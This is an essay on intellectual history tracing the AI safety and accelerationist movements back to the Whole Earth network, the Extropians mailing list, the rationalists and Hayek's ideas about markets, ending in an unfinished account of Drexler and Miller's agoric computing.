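# The countercultural and libertarian roots of the AI safety and accelerationist movements

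## The milieus, the movements and what counts as descent

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, funders and campaigners who work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The gravest are existential risks, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Accelerationists hold that AI and technology in general should advance as fast as possible. The two camps disagree on most questions of AI policy, but in the 1990s several people now in one camp or the other wrote to the same email list. It belonged to the Extropians, a largely libertarian group of futurists around the British philosopher Max More.

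In an August 1999 thread, Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of stopping the race to superhuman AI, wrote that he was "trying to accelerate AI". Yudkowsky (1999), *Re: IA vs. AI*, argued that without his efforts a war fought with nanotechnology would come first, AI second and the uploading of human minds into computers last. He wanted to speed up AI because it was the earliest desirable item on that list. He would leave it to the machines to decide whether to keep humans around, since they would know better, though he added that he would move against AIs if he thought they would cause harm. His signature included the line "Voting for Libertarians". The same message quotes More, who was warier. He preferred raising human intelligence to building independent superintelligent machines, and he had no interest in making way for a successor.

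In January 2026 Yudkowsky and More debated again online, joined by two other veterans of the list. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), Yudkowsky argued that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would stand ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. More emphasised the danger of forgoing advanced AI, which might save people now alive from dying of old age.

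They are not the only pair. Perry Metzger, who started the list, now chairs Alliance for the Future, which its *About Us* page describes as a Washington nonprofit set up to oppose "the escalating panic around AI". Its board includes Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), the pro-AI movement that began online in 2022.

The list may simply have been where anyone who took superhuman AI seriously in 1999 went to talk, rather than the source of both movements. If so, shared membership is weak evidence about where the ideas came from.

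### Four milieus and two movements

The oldest milieu is the Whole Earth network, the people and publications around Stewart Brand. It runs from the Whole Earth Catalog of 1968 through the WELL, an online forum, to the early years of *Wired* magazine. The Catalog was a guide to tools and books for readers who wanted to run their own lives. Brand also conceived the Long Now Foundation, which promotes responsibility over the next 10,000 years. The Nevada Museum of Art (2024), which holds the foundation's archive, describes the foundation's aim as a counterpoint to a "faster/cheaper" mindset. So the network does not consistently favor acceleration.

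The Extropians came twenty years later. More and Tom W. Bell, then students in Los Angeles, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and an institute and the mailing list followed. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995) described them to British newspaper readers as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members also wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. The institute's president, Natasha Vita-More, announced in *Extropy Institute's Future* (2006) that the board considered the institute's mission fulfilled.

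The rationalists formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong from 2006 on, aiming to reason better about everything, including AI. Two of their main early writers, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, had argued on the Extropians list. In late 2008 they debated online whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly.

Techno-libertarianism is the view that technology and markets, left free of the state, do the most to widen human freedom. It has no founder or membership, and it is the hardest of the four to trace because a person can pick it up in Silicon Valley without reading or joining anything.

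Early centers of the AI safety movement included Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. The Oxford institute closed in April 2024 after 19 years, as Ough (2025) recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy*. The accelerationists include Verdon's e/acc and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" Meyer (2023) judged "both political and utopian, despite his denials". The camps disagree most sharply about the probability of an existential catastrophe from human-level AI, which Verdon puts at "zero or near zero" (quoted in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*).

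| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1968 | Brand publishes the first Whole Earth Catalog |
| 1985 | The WELL opens |
| 1988 | More and Tom W. Bell launch *Extropy* |
| 1991 | Metzger starts the Extropians list |
| 1993 | *Wired* begins; the novelist Vernor Vinge publishes his essay on the singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to humans |
| 1994 | The Extropians hold their first conference, in Sunnyvale, California |
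| 1996 | The Extropians list gets a public archive; the Long Now Foundation begins |
| 1998 | Bostrom and others found the World Transhumanist Association |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and others found the Singularity Institute |
| 2005 | The Future of Humanity Institute opens |
| 2006 | The Extropy Institute winds up; Overcoming Bias begins |
| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate the speed of AI self-improvement |
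| 2009 | LessWrong opens |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2022 | e/acc begins online |
| 2023 | Andreessen publishes his manifesto |
| 2024 | The Future of Humanity Institute closes |
| 2026 | More, Yudkowsky and other list veterans debate AI |

### Libertarianism, transhumanism and effective altruism

Libertarianism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*, is a family of views that treat individual freedom as the highest political value and coercion as its opposite. Libertarians disagree about how much government is compatible with that freedom, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* distinguishes three positions. Classical liberals trust markets and distrust state power, but they accept state provision of public goods and even some tax-funded welfare. Defenders of the minimal state, such as the philosopher Robert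 Nozick, would allow it only police, courts and an army. Anarcho-capitalists would abolish government and leave protection to private firms.

Both Extropians and accelerationists appeal to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who is usually considered a classical liberal. Most Extropians went much further than Hayek in opposing the state. In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), a history of transhumanist political thought, Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier find that some Extropians wanted a minimal state and most wanted none.

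These degrees matter for judging whether someone has stayed true to their principles. A classical liberal can consistently call for regulation of a dangerous technology by treating protection from it as another public good, but an anarcho-capitalist who calls for the same regulation has either changed their mind or made an exception.

Transhumanism is the project of using technology to raise human capacities far beyond their present limits. It need not be libertarian. Bell and Taillandier begin their history with two British socialists of the 1920s, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who thought that remaking humanity required abolishing capitalism. Extropianism is the libertarian version, but even some people in the Extropian circle wanted transhumanism to be less closely tied to libertarianism. One purpose of the World Transhumanist Association was to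 open transhumanism to a wider range of politics. Bostrom later argued that states should coordinate against existential risks, which markets had little incentive to reduce. A researcher at his institute could therefore share the Extropians' hopes for posthuman life without sharing their politics.

Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose members use evidence to try to work out where money or a career does the most good. Some of its philosophers and donors drew on Bostrom's work to argue, without appealing to libertarian ideas, that reducing existential risk should be a main goal of giving because enormous numbers of people or digital minds may live in the future.

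### Evidence of descent, from strong to weak

Some claims of descent are very broad. *The Future Is Extropian* (Axios, 2025) traces Bitcoin, research on general AI, rationalism and the study of existential risk to the Extropian community. (Axios here is a former administrator of the community's mailing list, not the news outlet.) Assessing such broad claims requires some ranking of the evidence.

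The best evidence of descent is a person who belonged to both the older group and the newer one. Metzger clearly did. More named him as the list's founder in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation* (2001), and the Alliance's own site lists him as chairman. It is less clear what he carried from one to the other. He had long since stopped posting by 2001, and his biography on the site doesn't mention the Extropians. A member's views may also change, as Yudkowsky's did when he came to favor roughly the opposite of the policy he had once argued for on the list.

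A bare citation shows only that a writer knows a name and finds it useful. Andreessen's manifesto names Hayek among its "patron saints", so he plainly wants Hayek as an ancestor. But Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, points out that Hayek fiercely attacked what he called the religion of the engineers, a faith much like Andreessen's own. An argument that people take up, answer and return to is much better evidence of descent. In September 1998 list members spent two weeks discussing Vinge's singularity, and *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) preserves part of the exchange. Yudkowsky expected a few big breakthroughs in AI, while Hanson thought progress depended on many small insights. Ten years later they argued over much the same question on a blog, and a reader can trace the dispute from one forum to the other.

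A movement can also inherit from earlier institutions, though it may inherit only a way of organising. In Yudkowsky (1999), *History of ExI and Foresight?*, he asked the list how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, had found their first funders and volunteers and what their charters said. By November 2000 he was signing himself a research fellow of the Singularity Institute. That month another subscriber wished for an equivalent of Foresight for AI. In More (2000), *AI safeguards*, More replied that he already planned to raise the topic "Machine intelligence: Threat or opportunity?" at an Extropy Institute retreat. The posts show Yudkowsky looking to the older organisations as models for a new one, but they do not show that he adopted their politics.

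Money is even weaker evidence of descent, because funding can result from an idea's spread as easily as cause it. Bell and Taillandier connect Bostrom's arguments with more than $300 million of spending on AI safety since 2015. If they are right, the donors were persuaded before they gave, and the sum reflects the influence the arguments already had. To show descent through money, a historian would need to find a funder who supported both an older group and a newer one, and evidence that the funding changed what the recipients thought.

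Resemblance alone is weak evidence of descent. DT Next's *The Automation Race* correctly observes that some e/acc ideas "resemble" tenets of the Extropians, who also valued progress and resisted attempts to contain technology. But two groups can think alike because both read Hayek, or because both consist of engineers who dislike regulatory delays. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the resemblance is with influence than without it. If nine in ten heirs of the Extropians would oppose regulating AI, and eight in ten technology founders with no link to them would too, then finding that a founder opposes regulation favours descent by only nine to eight.

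An unusual or specific similarity is stronger evidence of descent than a general one. Verdon called his hardware company Extropic, and Tom W. Bell coined the word "extropy" in 1988. But a physicist looking for a word for the opposite of entropy might come up with it independently. Verdon's own account of where he got the name would be better evidence.

### The archives and their gaps

Brand's side of the story is the best preserved. Stanford University holds 53 linear feet of his letters, journals, manuscripts and tapes from 1954 to 2000, according to the Online Archive of California's *Stewart Brand papers*. Brand donated them in 2001, and the Online Archive of California has listed a further batch from 2017 as closed until processed. Stanford also holds the *Whole Earth Catalog Records*, which include editorial files and readers' letters but date mostly from 1974 to 1980, after the Catalog's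 first and most famous years. The Long Now archive in Nevada, unusually, contains years of email among the foundation's three founders.

The Extropians' printed record is good. Giulio Prisco, a member of their list since the 1990s, explains in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* that all seventeen issues of *Extropy* exist as scans, though some are not yet searchable.

In the mailing list's early years, subscribers had to agree not to store or publish one another's messages without permission. One subscriber recalled in *Re: PR disasters* (2000) that the rule was meant to keep people from censoring themselves for fear that their words would cause them trouble later. Posts began to appear in a public archive only in July 1996, after the list moved to a new server. Within days, Freeman (1996) wrote in *History/archive of list* that anything of value from the earlier period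 was "essentially lost". Replying in August 1996, More suggested that old subscribers repost whatever they thought especially valuable.

The gap therefore covers about five years, from the list's founding to the middle of 1996. Some messages survive because somebody copied them elsewhere. Whitaker (1994), *Pre-Extro I conference party*, is an invitation sent to both the Extropians and the cypherpunks, activists for private encryption. It is decent evidence that the two circles mixed, but it doesn't show what anyone said at the party.

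For the years after 1996, the problem is too much material. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* began with 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors, and grew to 256,000 messages once its maker added the successor list. SL4, a list that Yudkowsky started for people already comfortable with the idea of a singularity, also had a public archive. But these archives contain only public posts, and conversations with donors, or between friends who were changing their minds, mostly went unrecorded.

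Participants have also written much of the history, and they have a stake in it. Prisco and Axios celebrate the list. Luke Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute when he compiled *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk. Bostrom, by contrast, wished the list had been forgotten. In January 2023 he heard that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material, and in *Apology for an Old Email* he repudiated a message he had written 26 years earlier that contained a racial slur. He wrote that it would probably have been best for all the list's words "to have been buried and forgotten".

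Hindsight also distorts the picture, because accounts of the list tend to name the members who later became famous. The introduction to the interactive archive repeats eleven such names, including Bostrom, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Julian Assange. Nobody seems to have asked what became of the other two thousand or so. Without knowing how many went into AI safety, accelerationism or neither, we cannot tell whether the list shaped its members' later views or merely attracted a few people who would have been prominent anyway.

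## Tools and personal power: the Whole Earth network

Fred Turner, who teaches communication at Stanford, is the main historian of the Whole Earth network. In the winter of 1964, students marching for free speech at Berkeley hung punched computer cards around their necks because they associated computers with bureaucracy and the military. Thirty years later, former hippies were writing in *Wired* that computers would set people free. In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, Turner (2006) explained this change by following Brand and his associates from 1968 to 1998. The book's account ends before the rationalists or e/acc existed, so applying it to them extends Turner's argument.

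### Two countercultures

Turner divides the counterculture into two groups. The New Left, based in Berkeley, tried to change politics by marching and organising. Those Turner calls the New Communalists had given up on politics. They hoped to change society by changing consciousness, with the help of small-scale technologies such as stereos, strobe lights and LSD, and many left the cities to found communes. *Where the Counterculture Met the New Economy* (Turner, 2005) cites estimates that Americans founded between 2,000 and 6,000 communes in the seven years after 1965, compared with a little over 600 in the two centuries before.

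Other historians had described a single counterculture, whose members marched against the Vietnam War by day and took LSD at night. Turner thinks that people who lived through the decade told the story that way to celebrate their own part in it. He told Jasmine Sun, in *from counterculture to cyberculture (ft. fred turner)*, that when he mentioned Brand to Todd Gitlin, a leader of Students for a Democratic Society, Gitlin replied "Ugh, that guy". Brand said the same about Gitlin. The anecdote is good evidence that the two men disliked each other, but not of how many people around them both marched and took LSD.

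Turner traces the New Communalists' ideas to the military research world that they thought they were rejecting. In the laboratories of the Second World War and the Cold War, scientists and soldiers from different fields had worked together informally, with little regard for rank. They had also taken up cybernetics, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's science of control through communication, which treats machines, animals and societies as systems that process information. Hippies read Wiener too, and according to Turner, a generation that had grown up under the threat of nuclear war found comfort in the idea of the world as one connected pattern of information.

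The other main source was Buckminster Fuller, the designer who patented the geodesic dome. Fuller thought that industry had grown too large and concentrated resources in too few hands. He proposed a "comprehensive designer" who would adapt the products of mass industry for individual use. This idea let the New Communalists reject weapons and corporations while keeping consumer goods such as stereos. Brand summarized it at the front of the Catalog: "We are as gods and might as well get good at it."

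The same sources could have supported nearly the opposite lesson. Wiener had worked on anti-aircraft weapons, and the journalist Brian Doherty points out in *Cold war meets counterculture*, his review of Turner's book, that cybernetic writing was full of talk about social control. In Doherty's reading, Fuller's designers would have had power over other people's decisions. Someone who took cybernetics seriously might conclude that individuals should have better tools, or that experts should learn to steer the whole system before it runs out of control. Brand mostly drew the first conclusion, at least in 1968.

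### From the Catalog to *Wired*

In the spring of 1968 Brand had just inherited $100,000 in stock. He wondered how to help his friends who were moving to the country, and thought of the L.L.Bean mail-order catalogue. The first Whole Earth Catalog had 61 pages and listed 133 items, among them Fuller's books, a one-man sawmill and a Hewlett-Packard desktop calculator that cost $4,900. Each entry gave a short review, a price and directions for getting the item, which Brand did not sell himself. Within four years the Catalog had grown to more than 400 pages and sold over 1.5 million copies.

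Turner counted the items in the *Whole Earth Catalog* and found that about 80% were books. He concludes that the Catalog was much less about farming than it seemed, and that it mainly offered readers new ways to imagine their place in the world. The count alone doesn't establish this, because a book can also be a farming tool, such as a manual on keeping goats, and one that is cheap to mail. A count by subject would be a better test. Turner's case is stronger where he points to particular entries, such as Wiener's *Cybernetics*, that no commune needed for producing food.

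The Catalog also showed its readers where to find one another. People who wrote in to recommend products gave their addresses, so readers who knew only that communes existed could look them up. Turner describes the Catalog as a map of a social world and calls it a "network forum", a place in print, online or in a room where members of separate groups meet, work together and come to see themselves as belonging to one network. They keep their ties to their original groups but develop a common language, which they bring back to those groups. In the Catalog, letters from high-technology researchers ran next to reports from rural hippies. This let the communards compare their projects with the achievements of American industry and let the engineers think of their circuits as tools for changing consciousness.

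This idea helps historians trace descent because they can check whether a forum led people who had not known each other before to work together and use the same words. Turner finds this pattern repeatedly. In the mid-1980s Larry Brilliant, who had lived on the Hog Farm commune, suggested to Brand that they put the Catalog's items online, and the result was the WELL. Howard Rheingold, a user, popularised the phrase "virtual community" to describe the friendships he formed there. Many members were freelancers in the Bay Area's computer and media businesses, and they also used the WELL to trade information and find their next job. Turner thinks countercultural talk of community survived so well in the 1980s because it had become useful to people without steady employers.

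Brand and his friends then did the same for large corporations. He co-founded the Global Business Network, a consultancy whose clients included Royal Dutch Shell. Issues in Science and Technology's *How the Internet Got Its Groove*, a review of the book, traces the idea of tools from the Catalog through the WELL to this firm. *Wired* followed in 1993, with Kevin Kelly, a former editor of the *Whole Earth Review*, as executive editor. Kelly described the world as a set of interlocking information systems that were wearing away the old bureaucracies. The magazine wrote admiringly about people from the WELL and the Global Business Network, as well as Bill Gates and Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, whom it put on its cover in August 1995. By then, many people around *Wired* believed that government should pull back and deregulate the technology industries.

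Turner disagrees with the usual explanation, that business co-opted an innocent counterculture and emptied it of its ideals. He jokingly calls this story the "Bambi Syndrome". Brand had modelled his first venture on a retailer, and he and his friend Paul Hawken, who founded a garden-supply company, believed that business was the best way to bring about social change. When the communes collapsed, their former members needed work, and the computer industry was nearby and they had no objection to it. Gingrich hated the drugs and the free love, but he could agree with Brand about entrepreneurs and about bypassing traditional forms of government.

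Turner concedes that the older account is partly true, and he is probably right to. Brand, who founded the Whole Earth Catalog, was unusually comfortable with business and did not have to abandon his principles to consult for Shell. A history organised around him will therefore find more continuity than one organised around, say, the communards who never wrote to him. But Turner's evidence is convincing for the network itself, which is what matters here.

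### The Californian Ideology

Eleven years before Turner's book, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two lecturers at the University of Westminster in London, gave a much angrier account of the same people in *The Californian Ideology* (1995). They asked how hippies and free-market conservatives had come to share a faith in computers.

1. The computer and media industries depend on a "virtual class" of engineers, designers and writers, whom managers cannot discipline like workers on an assembly line. These people have good pay and control over their own pace of work, but they live from one fixed-term contract to the next.
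2. They therefore enjoy freedoms that the hippies won while depending on the market for their living, and they would like a politics that does not force them to choose between the two.
3. Technological determinism supplies one. Following the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, they expect new media to undermine big business and big government whatever anyone does. Rheingold looks forward to an "electronic agora" where people give and share freely, Gingrich's allies to an electronic marketplace, and the virtual class can believe in both.
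4. Hostility to the state holds the mixture together. The left dislikes the government for funding the military, and the right dislikes it for interfering with markets.
5. This hostility rests on bad history. American taxpayers paid for much of the development of computers and for almost all of the Internet's first twenty years, and hobbyists who shared their work for nothing did a good deal of the rest.

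Barbrook and Cameron concluded that Europeans should stop copying California and plan openly for a mixed economy. Their model was Minitel, the online network that the French state launched in the early 1980s by giving away terminals.

Barbrook and Cameron disagree with Turner about the 1960s. They treat the hippies as part of the New Left. Their account begins with the police raid that Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, ordered on People's Park in Berkeley in May 1969, and it blames the movement's eventual defeat on repression and "cultural co-option". If they are right, the love of markets came later, from the New Right, and a technology founder who quotes Brand today may owe more to the politics of Gingrich's 1990s than to the Catalog. Turner's account implies that the love of markets was part of what the counterculture passed on from the beginning.

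Turner has much better evidence on this point than Barbrook and Cameron. He worked in the archives of both the Catalog and the WELL, and he interviewed Brand, Rheingold and a dozen other central contributors. Barbrook told Nathan Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that he and Cameron wrote their essay to promote a new master's course and were far too busy setting it up to do their own research in the Bay Area. They relied on books and magazines they already had and on what they could find online. Others have since found some support for their argument. Thomas Streeter (1999), in *That Deep Romantic Chasm*, studied the careers of Brand and the hypertext pioneer Ted Nelson to ask why faith in markets had come to seem "even a little bit thrilling", and he found that the two careers supported the argument.

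The fifth premise is historically accurate, but it doesn't follow that everyone in California had forgotten it. Brand (1972) reported for *Rolling Stone* on a computer-game tournament at Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and told readers that computers were coming to the people, perhaps the best news "since psychedelics". He credited this partly to an "astonishingly enlightened research program" at the Defense Department. So the network's founder praised state-funded research and personal liberation in the same article. It is less clear whether *Wired*'s contributors remembered this in 1995. The magazine's publisher, Louis Rossetto, replied that the essay showed "profound ignorance of economics" and that European governments had spent taxes on a series of failed technology projects. These objections concern the essay's proposed remedy and don't affect its history of the Internet's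 funding.

A more serious objection is that Silicon Valley was never as libertarian as the essay suggests. David Hudson, who wrote about the Internet at the time, complained that Barbrook and Cameron had mistaken *Wired*'s opinions for those of the whole industry, where opinions varied. American Affairs' *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* (2025) backs up a similar complaint with a survey that David Broockman, Greg Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra published in 2017. In it, 24% of technology elites wanted a hands-off government, compared with 44% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. The elites tended to favour universal health care and higher taxes on the rich, but they disliked labour unions and many kinds of regulation, and 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers.

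The survey came 22 years after the essay and covered founders and leaders, not the contract workers of the virtual class, so it cannot settle what those workers believed in 1995. It does suggest that the essay treats attitudes to the size of the state and attitudes to regulation as one. The Californian Ideology looks wrong about what technology leaders think of the size of the state, but it better describes their views on regulation, which is the main subject of the current argument over AI policy.

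Barbrook and Cameron also wrote briefly about AI. They called the Extropians a "cult" whose members fantasised about leaving the body to become living machines. They saw the pursuit of AI as a wish for a strong and loyal slave, prompted by white Californians' fear of the people who cleaned their houses and made their chips. Gary Kamiya of *Salon*, who otherwise found the essay's main points valid, thought this part ludicrous. Barbrook and Cameron were sure that people would always have to invent, build and maintain the machines, and they never considered that an artificial servant might disobey. Both the AI safety movement and the accelerationists, by contrast, start from the assumption that AI could one day do such work without us.

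### The essay at thirty

The essay's thirtieth anniversary fell in August 2025, a few months after the heads of several technology companies stood behind Donald Trump at his inauguration. In *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well*, Schneider (2025) saw the scene as a repeat of Gingrich's *Wired* cover. He argues that the ideology seemed to retreat during Trump's first term, when employees staged walkouts, formed unions and made their companies give up military contracts. It returned when companies laid off their trust and safety teams and used competition with China to justify taking military work again. Schneider's strongest evidence is Marc Andreessen's statement to the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that "the Californian ideology was real and correct".

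The target of a polemic rarely adopts its title. Andreessen's remark shows that he recognises himself in at least some version of the description, but it isn't evidence that he got his views from Brand or *Wired*.

An essay in *American Affairs* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same events. It questions whether technologists were libertarians, since they were founding think tanks in Washington, backing candidates for the San Francisco school board and joining the federal government. The essay argues that "tech" broke up after the public turned against it in the mid-2010s, and that its successors include effective altruists, who tend to work with the government, and a New Right that wants to remake the government. Tech's leaders are openly in conflict over AI.

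I do not think joining the government refutes Barbrook and Cameron, who pointed out that supposedly libertarian chip makers joined a state-sponsored cartel when Japanese competition threatened them. They thought the anti-statism was selective all along. But their defenders risk relying on a theory that is hard to test, because it counts both avoiding the state and taking it over as confirmation. Turner seems to think something has changed. He revisited his book in April 2025 for New Books Network's *Fred Turner on Countercultures, Cybercultures, and Californian and Texan Ideologies*, and has since published an essay in *The Baffler*, "The Texan Ideology".

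### From space colonies to superintelligence

The best connection between the Whole Earth network and the people who now argue about AI starts with space colonies. In 1974 the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill held a small conference on building colonies in orbit, with money from the Point Foundation, which Brand had set up to give away the Catalog's profits. Brand then promoted O'Neill's plans in *CoEvolution Quarterly*, the Catalog's successor, and in 1977 he edited *Space Colonies*, a book with arguments on both sides. Many of his readers were appalled. The farmer and essayist Wendell Berry thought the colonies would appeal to people who could not face changing how they lived on Earth.

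Eric Drexler attended the 1974 conference as a first-year student at MIT. He later took part in NASA's summer studies of space settlement, and in 1986 he published *Engines of Creation*, which predicted machines the size of molecules and warned that these machines and advanced AI could each be catastrophic in the wrong hands. The same year, he founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson and James Bennett to prepare the world for such technologies. Brand joined its board of advisors, and in 1991 he wrote the foreword to a popular book on nanotechnology by Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. Drexler later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where in 2019 he published a long report on how superhuman AI might be made safe.

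Drexler passed through Brand's circle and ended up in the AI safety movement. Foresight is an institutional link, as one of the two organisations whose origins Yudkowsky asked about in 1999, the year before he co-founded his own. But the early connection to Brand is weaker than it looks. Drexler went to Princeton because of O'Neill. Brand's foundation helped to pay for the meeting, and much later Brand lent his name to Drexler's cause. Neither the money nor the endorsement shows that Drexler took any idea from the Catalog, and he might well have written the same book without Brand.

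The *Whole Earth Review* also printed Vernor Vinge's essay on the singularity, in its Winter 1993 issue. The magazine certainly helped distribute the argument, but it was not the source. Vinge had presented the paper in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA, and had sketched the idea in *Omni* ten years earlier. The *Review* brought the finished argument to new readers, but it does not seem to have reached the most important one, Yudkowsky, that way. He has recalled finding it as a teenager in a collection of Vinge's stories.

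The influence of Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994) is harder to establish. Kelly argued that beehives, ecosystems and economies all manage without anyone in charge, and that engineers who want machines to learn and adapt will have to give up full control of them. Barbrook and Cameron cite the book for the view that the market's invisible hand and Darwinian evolution are the same thing. Much of this resembles what today's accelerationists write, and Andreessen's manifesto lists both Kelly and Brand among its patron saints. But a resemblance and a citation are limited evidence of influence, and AI safety researchers share some of the same ideas. They are worried because they also believe that people may be unable to control machines that learn.

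In October 1994, Kelly's magazine *Wired* introduced the Extropians to a large public with Ed Regis's "Meet the Extropians", an article of several pages. We don't know whether the article led readers to join the Extropians' mailing list, or whether regulars on the WELL were already there. We may never be able to check, because most of the list's messages from those years are lost. *Wired* also published an opposing view of the future that the Extropians wanted. In a long essay in April 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed that humanity give up research into the most dangerous technologies, including intelligent robots.

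People who encountered the idea of superintelligence did not always accept it. Kelly is the best example, because he rejected it although hardly anyone outside the Extropian circle can have had more exposure to it. He had edited the *Whole Earth Review*, and he was executive editor of *Wired* when it profiled the Extropians. In his 2010 book *What Technology Wants*, he even adopted a version of More's proactionary principle, the rule that people should weigh the drawbacks of restricting a technology as seriously as those of allowing it.

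Kelly set out his reasons in a 2017 essay, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He argued that intelligence is not a single quantity, so it makes little sense to say that machines will have more of it than people. He also argued that human minds are not general-purpose and artificial ones will not be either, that there is no evidence intelligence can grow without limit, and that even a very clever machine would have to run experiments, which take time. If Kelly was right, people had no reason to fear a sudden takeover or to hurry towards sudden abundance. He expected many different kinds of artificial mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others, a view similar to the way the Catalog presented its tools.

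## Spontaneous order: the Extropians and the market as a model of intelligence

Kevin Kelly wrote about beehives and economies that run with nobody in charge. The Extropians made the same idea one of their five principles, calling it spontaneous order, Hayek's term for order that arises from many people's choices without anyone designing it. Some people in their circle hoped to build computers that worked this way.

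### Hayek's argument about knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked what a planner would need to know to run an economy well. Finding the best plan would be a matter of logic if one mind had all the facts about people's wants and the available resources, but nobody does. Much of the relevant knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. People on the spot know these things, but a central office cannot learn them from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together items whose differences may matter to the decision.

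So the people on the spot should decide. They also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, tin becomes more expensive. Its users buy less of it, and some switch to substitutes, which also become more expensive. Hardly any of these people know why the price of tin rose, and they don't need to know in order to adjust.

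Hayek accepted that well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, and he did not think that prices work perfectly. He complained that critics made his view sound as if the best possible system had grown up by a miracle. In his account, people stumbled on the price system without understanding it, and without it, they might have built some quite different civilisation.

Hayek developed the phrase "spontaneous order" in work after the 1945 essay, which doesn't contain it. Max More used the phrase much more loosely. *Order Without Orderers* (More, 1991) lists crystals, living species, languages, markets and artificial neural networks as spontaneous orders. More thought people overlook such orders because the orders are complex and abstract and have no purpose of their own. He compared socialists to believers in a creator, arguing that neither could see how order might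 arise without a designer, and suggested that this parallel explained why so many Extropians were both atheists and free marketeers.

The comparison with evolution is weaker than Hayek's own argument. Natural selection preserves whatever reproduces, whether or not it is good for anybody, while producers can learn from prices what other people want. A person can consistently accept evolution and reject free markets. J. B. S. Haldane, who helped found the mathematical theory of natural selection, was a socialist.

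More thought that spontaneous order in a market depends on rules, chiefly private property and bans on theft and fraud, but he left open whether enforcing them requires a state. Hayek compared a producer watching prices to an engineer watching dials, but a market differs from a cybernetic control system such as a thermostat because nobody sets a goal for the market. Cyberneticians also studied self-organising systems, which settle into a pattern by themselves, and More told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that this research supported his economics. The research shows that order can arise without a director, but not that the order will be good. Self-organising systems need not contain people with plans to coordinate, so studying them provides little evidence about whether a market coordinates plans well.

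Max More thought that a computer could not do the planner's job, however much data it could process, because official figures are out of date by the time they appear and producers know things that they cannot put into words. The first reason looks much weaker if a machine can record every sale as it happens. The second is stronger, but it would also fail if machines did the producers' work, because they would then have the producers' knowledge.

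### Programs that pay rent

Mark Miller of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and Eric Drexler, the space-colony advocate discussed earlier, turned Hayek's argument into a theory of computing in *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988). The first programmers could plan everything a small machine did. As programs grew, one part would change data that another relied on, so programmers learned to divide programs into "objects" that could not tamper with each other's contents. Miller and Drexler saw this as a reinvention of property rights. But the operating system still allocated memory and processor time by fixed general rules, much as a central planner would.

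They proposed that objects should buy and sell these resources, and they called such systems "agoric", after the Greek word for a marketplace. CommerceNet reports that the idea of selling computer time may go back to 1968, when Ivan Sutherland auctioned slots on a shared machine. In an agoric system, the programs themselves would bid.

Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, worked out rules for renting memory. With invented numbers, the rules work like this:

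1. A machine has 100 kilobytes to let. Program A wants 60 of them to store answers that it would otherwise have to compute again. It receives 30 requests an hour and saves 10 cents on each, so the space is worth 300 cents an hour to it. A bids 5 cents per kilobyte.
2. Program B also wants 60 kilobytes, but it receives only 18 requests an hour. The space is worth 180 cents to it, so B bids 3 cents.
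3. The landlord, which is also a program, accepts the highest bid first. A gets its space, and B's request doesn't fit into what remains. The rent is the highest losing bid, so A pays 3 cents per kilobyte, or 180 cents an hour.
4. A's requests later fall to 12 an hour, and the space is now worth only 2 cents per kilobyte to it. B's bid is higher than that, so A moves out and gets back its unused rent. If A leaves a bid of 2 cents on the list, B pays 2 cents.

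Neither program gains by bidding more or less than the space is worth to it. If B had bid 6 cents at the start, it would have won and paid 5 cents, A's bid, for space worth 3 cents to it. Neither program needs information about what the other does, just as the users of tin need not know about the mine. The example leaves 40 kilobytes empty, and Drexler and Miller would avoid such waste by limiting each request to about 1% of the memory.

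A program that nobody uses earns nothing, cannot pay its rent and loses its space. This would clear out abandoned data even on the machines of companies that don't trust each other. But some programs are worth keeping even though hardly anyone uses them. Drexler and Miller's example was a program with plans for coping with an asteroid impact. If several other programs rely on such a program, each does better if the others pay its rent.

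They solved this by treating the rent as an investment. Those who paid it would receive a dividend whenever anyone used the program, funded by a surcharge on each use. Suppose the rent is 10 and two clients will each use the program five times. If both report honestly, each bears a net cost of 5. If one instead claims it will never use the program, it pays no rent but later pays the other 10 in surcharges.

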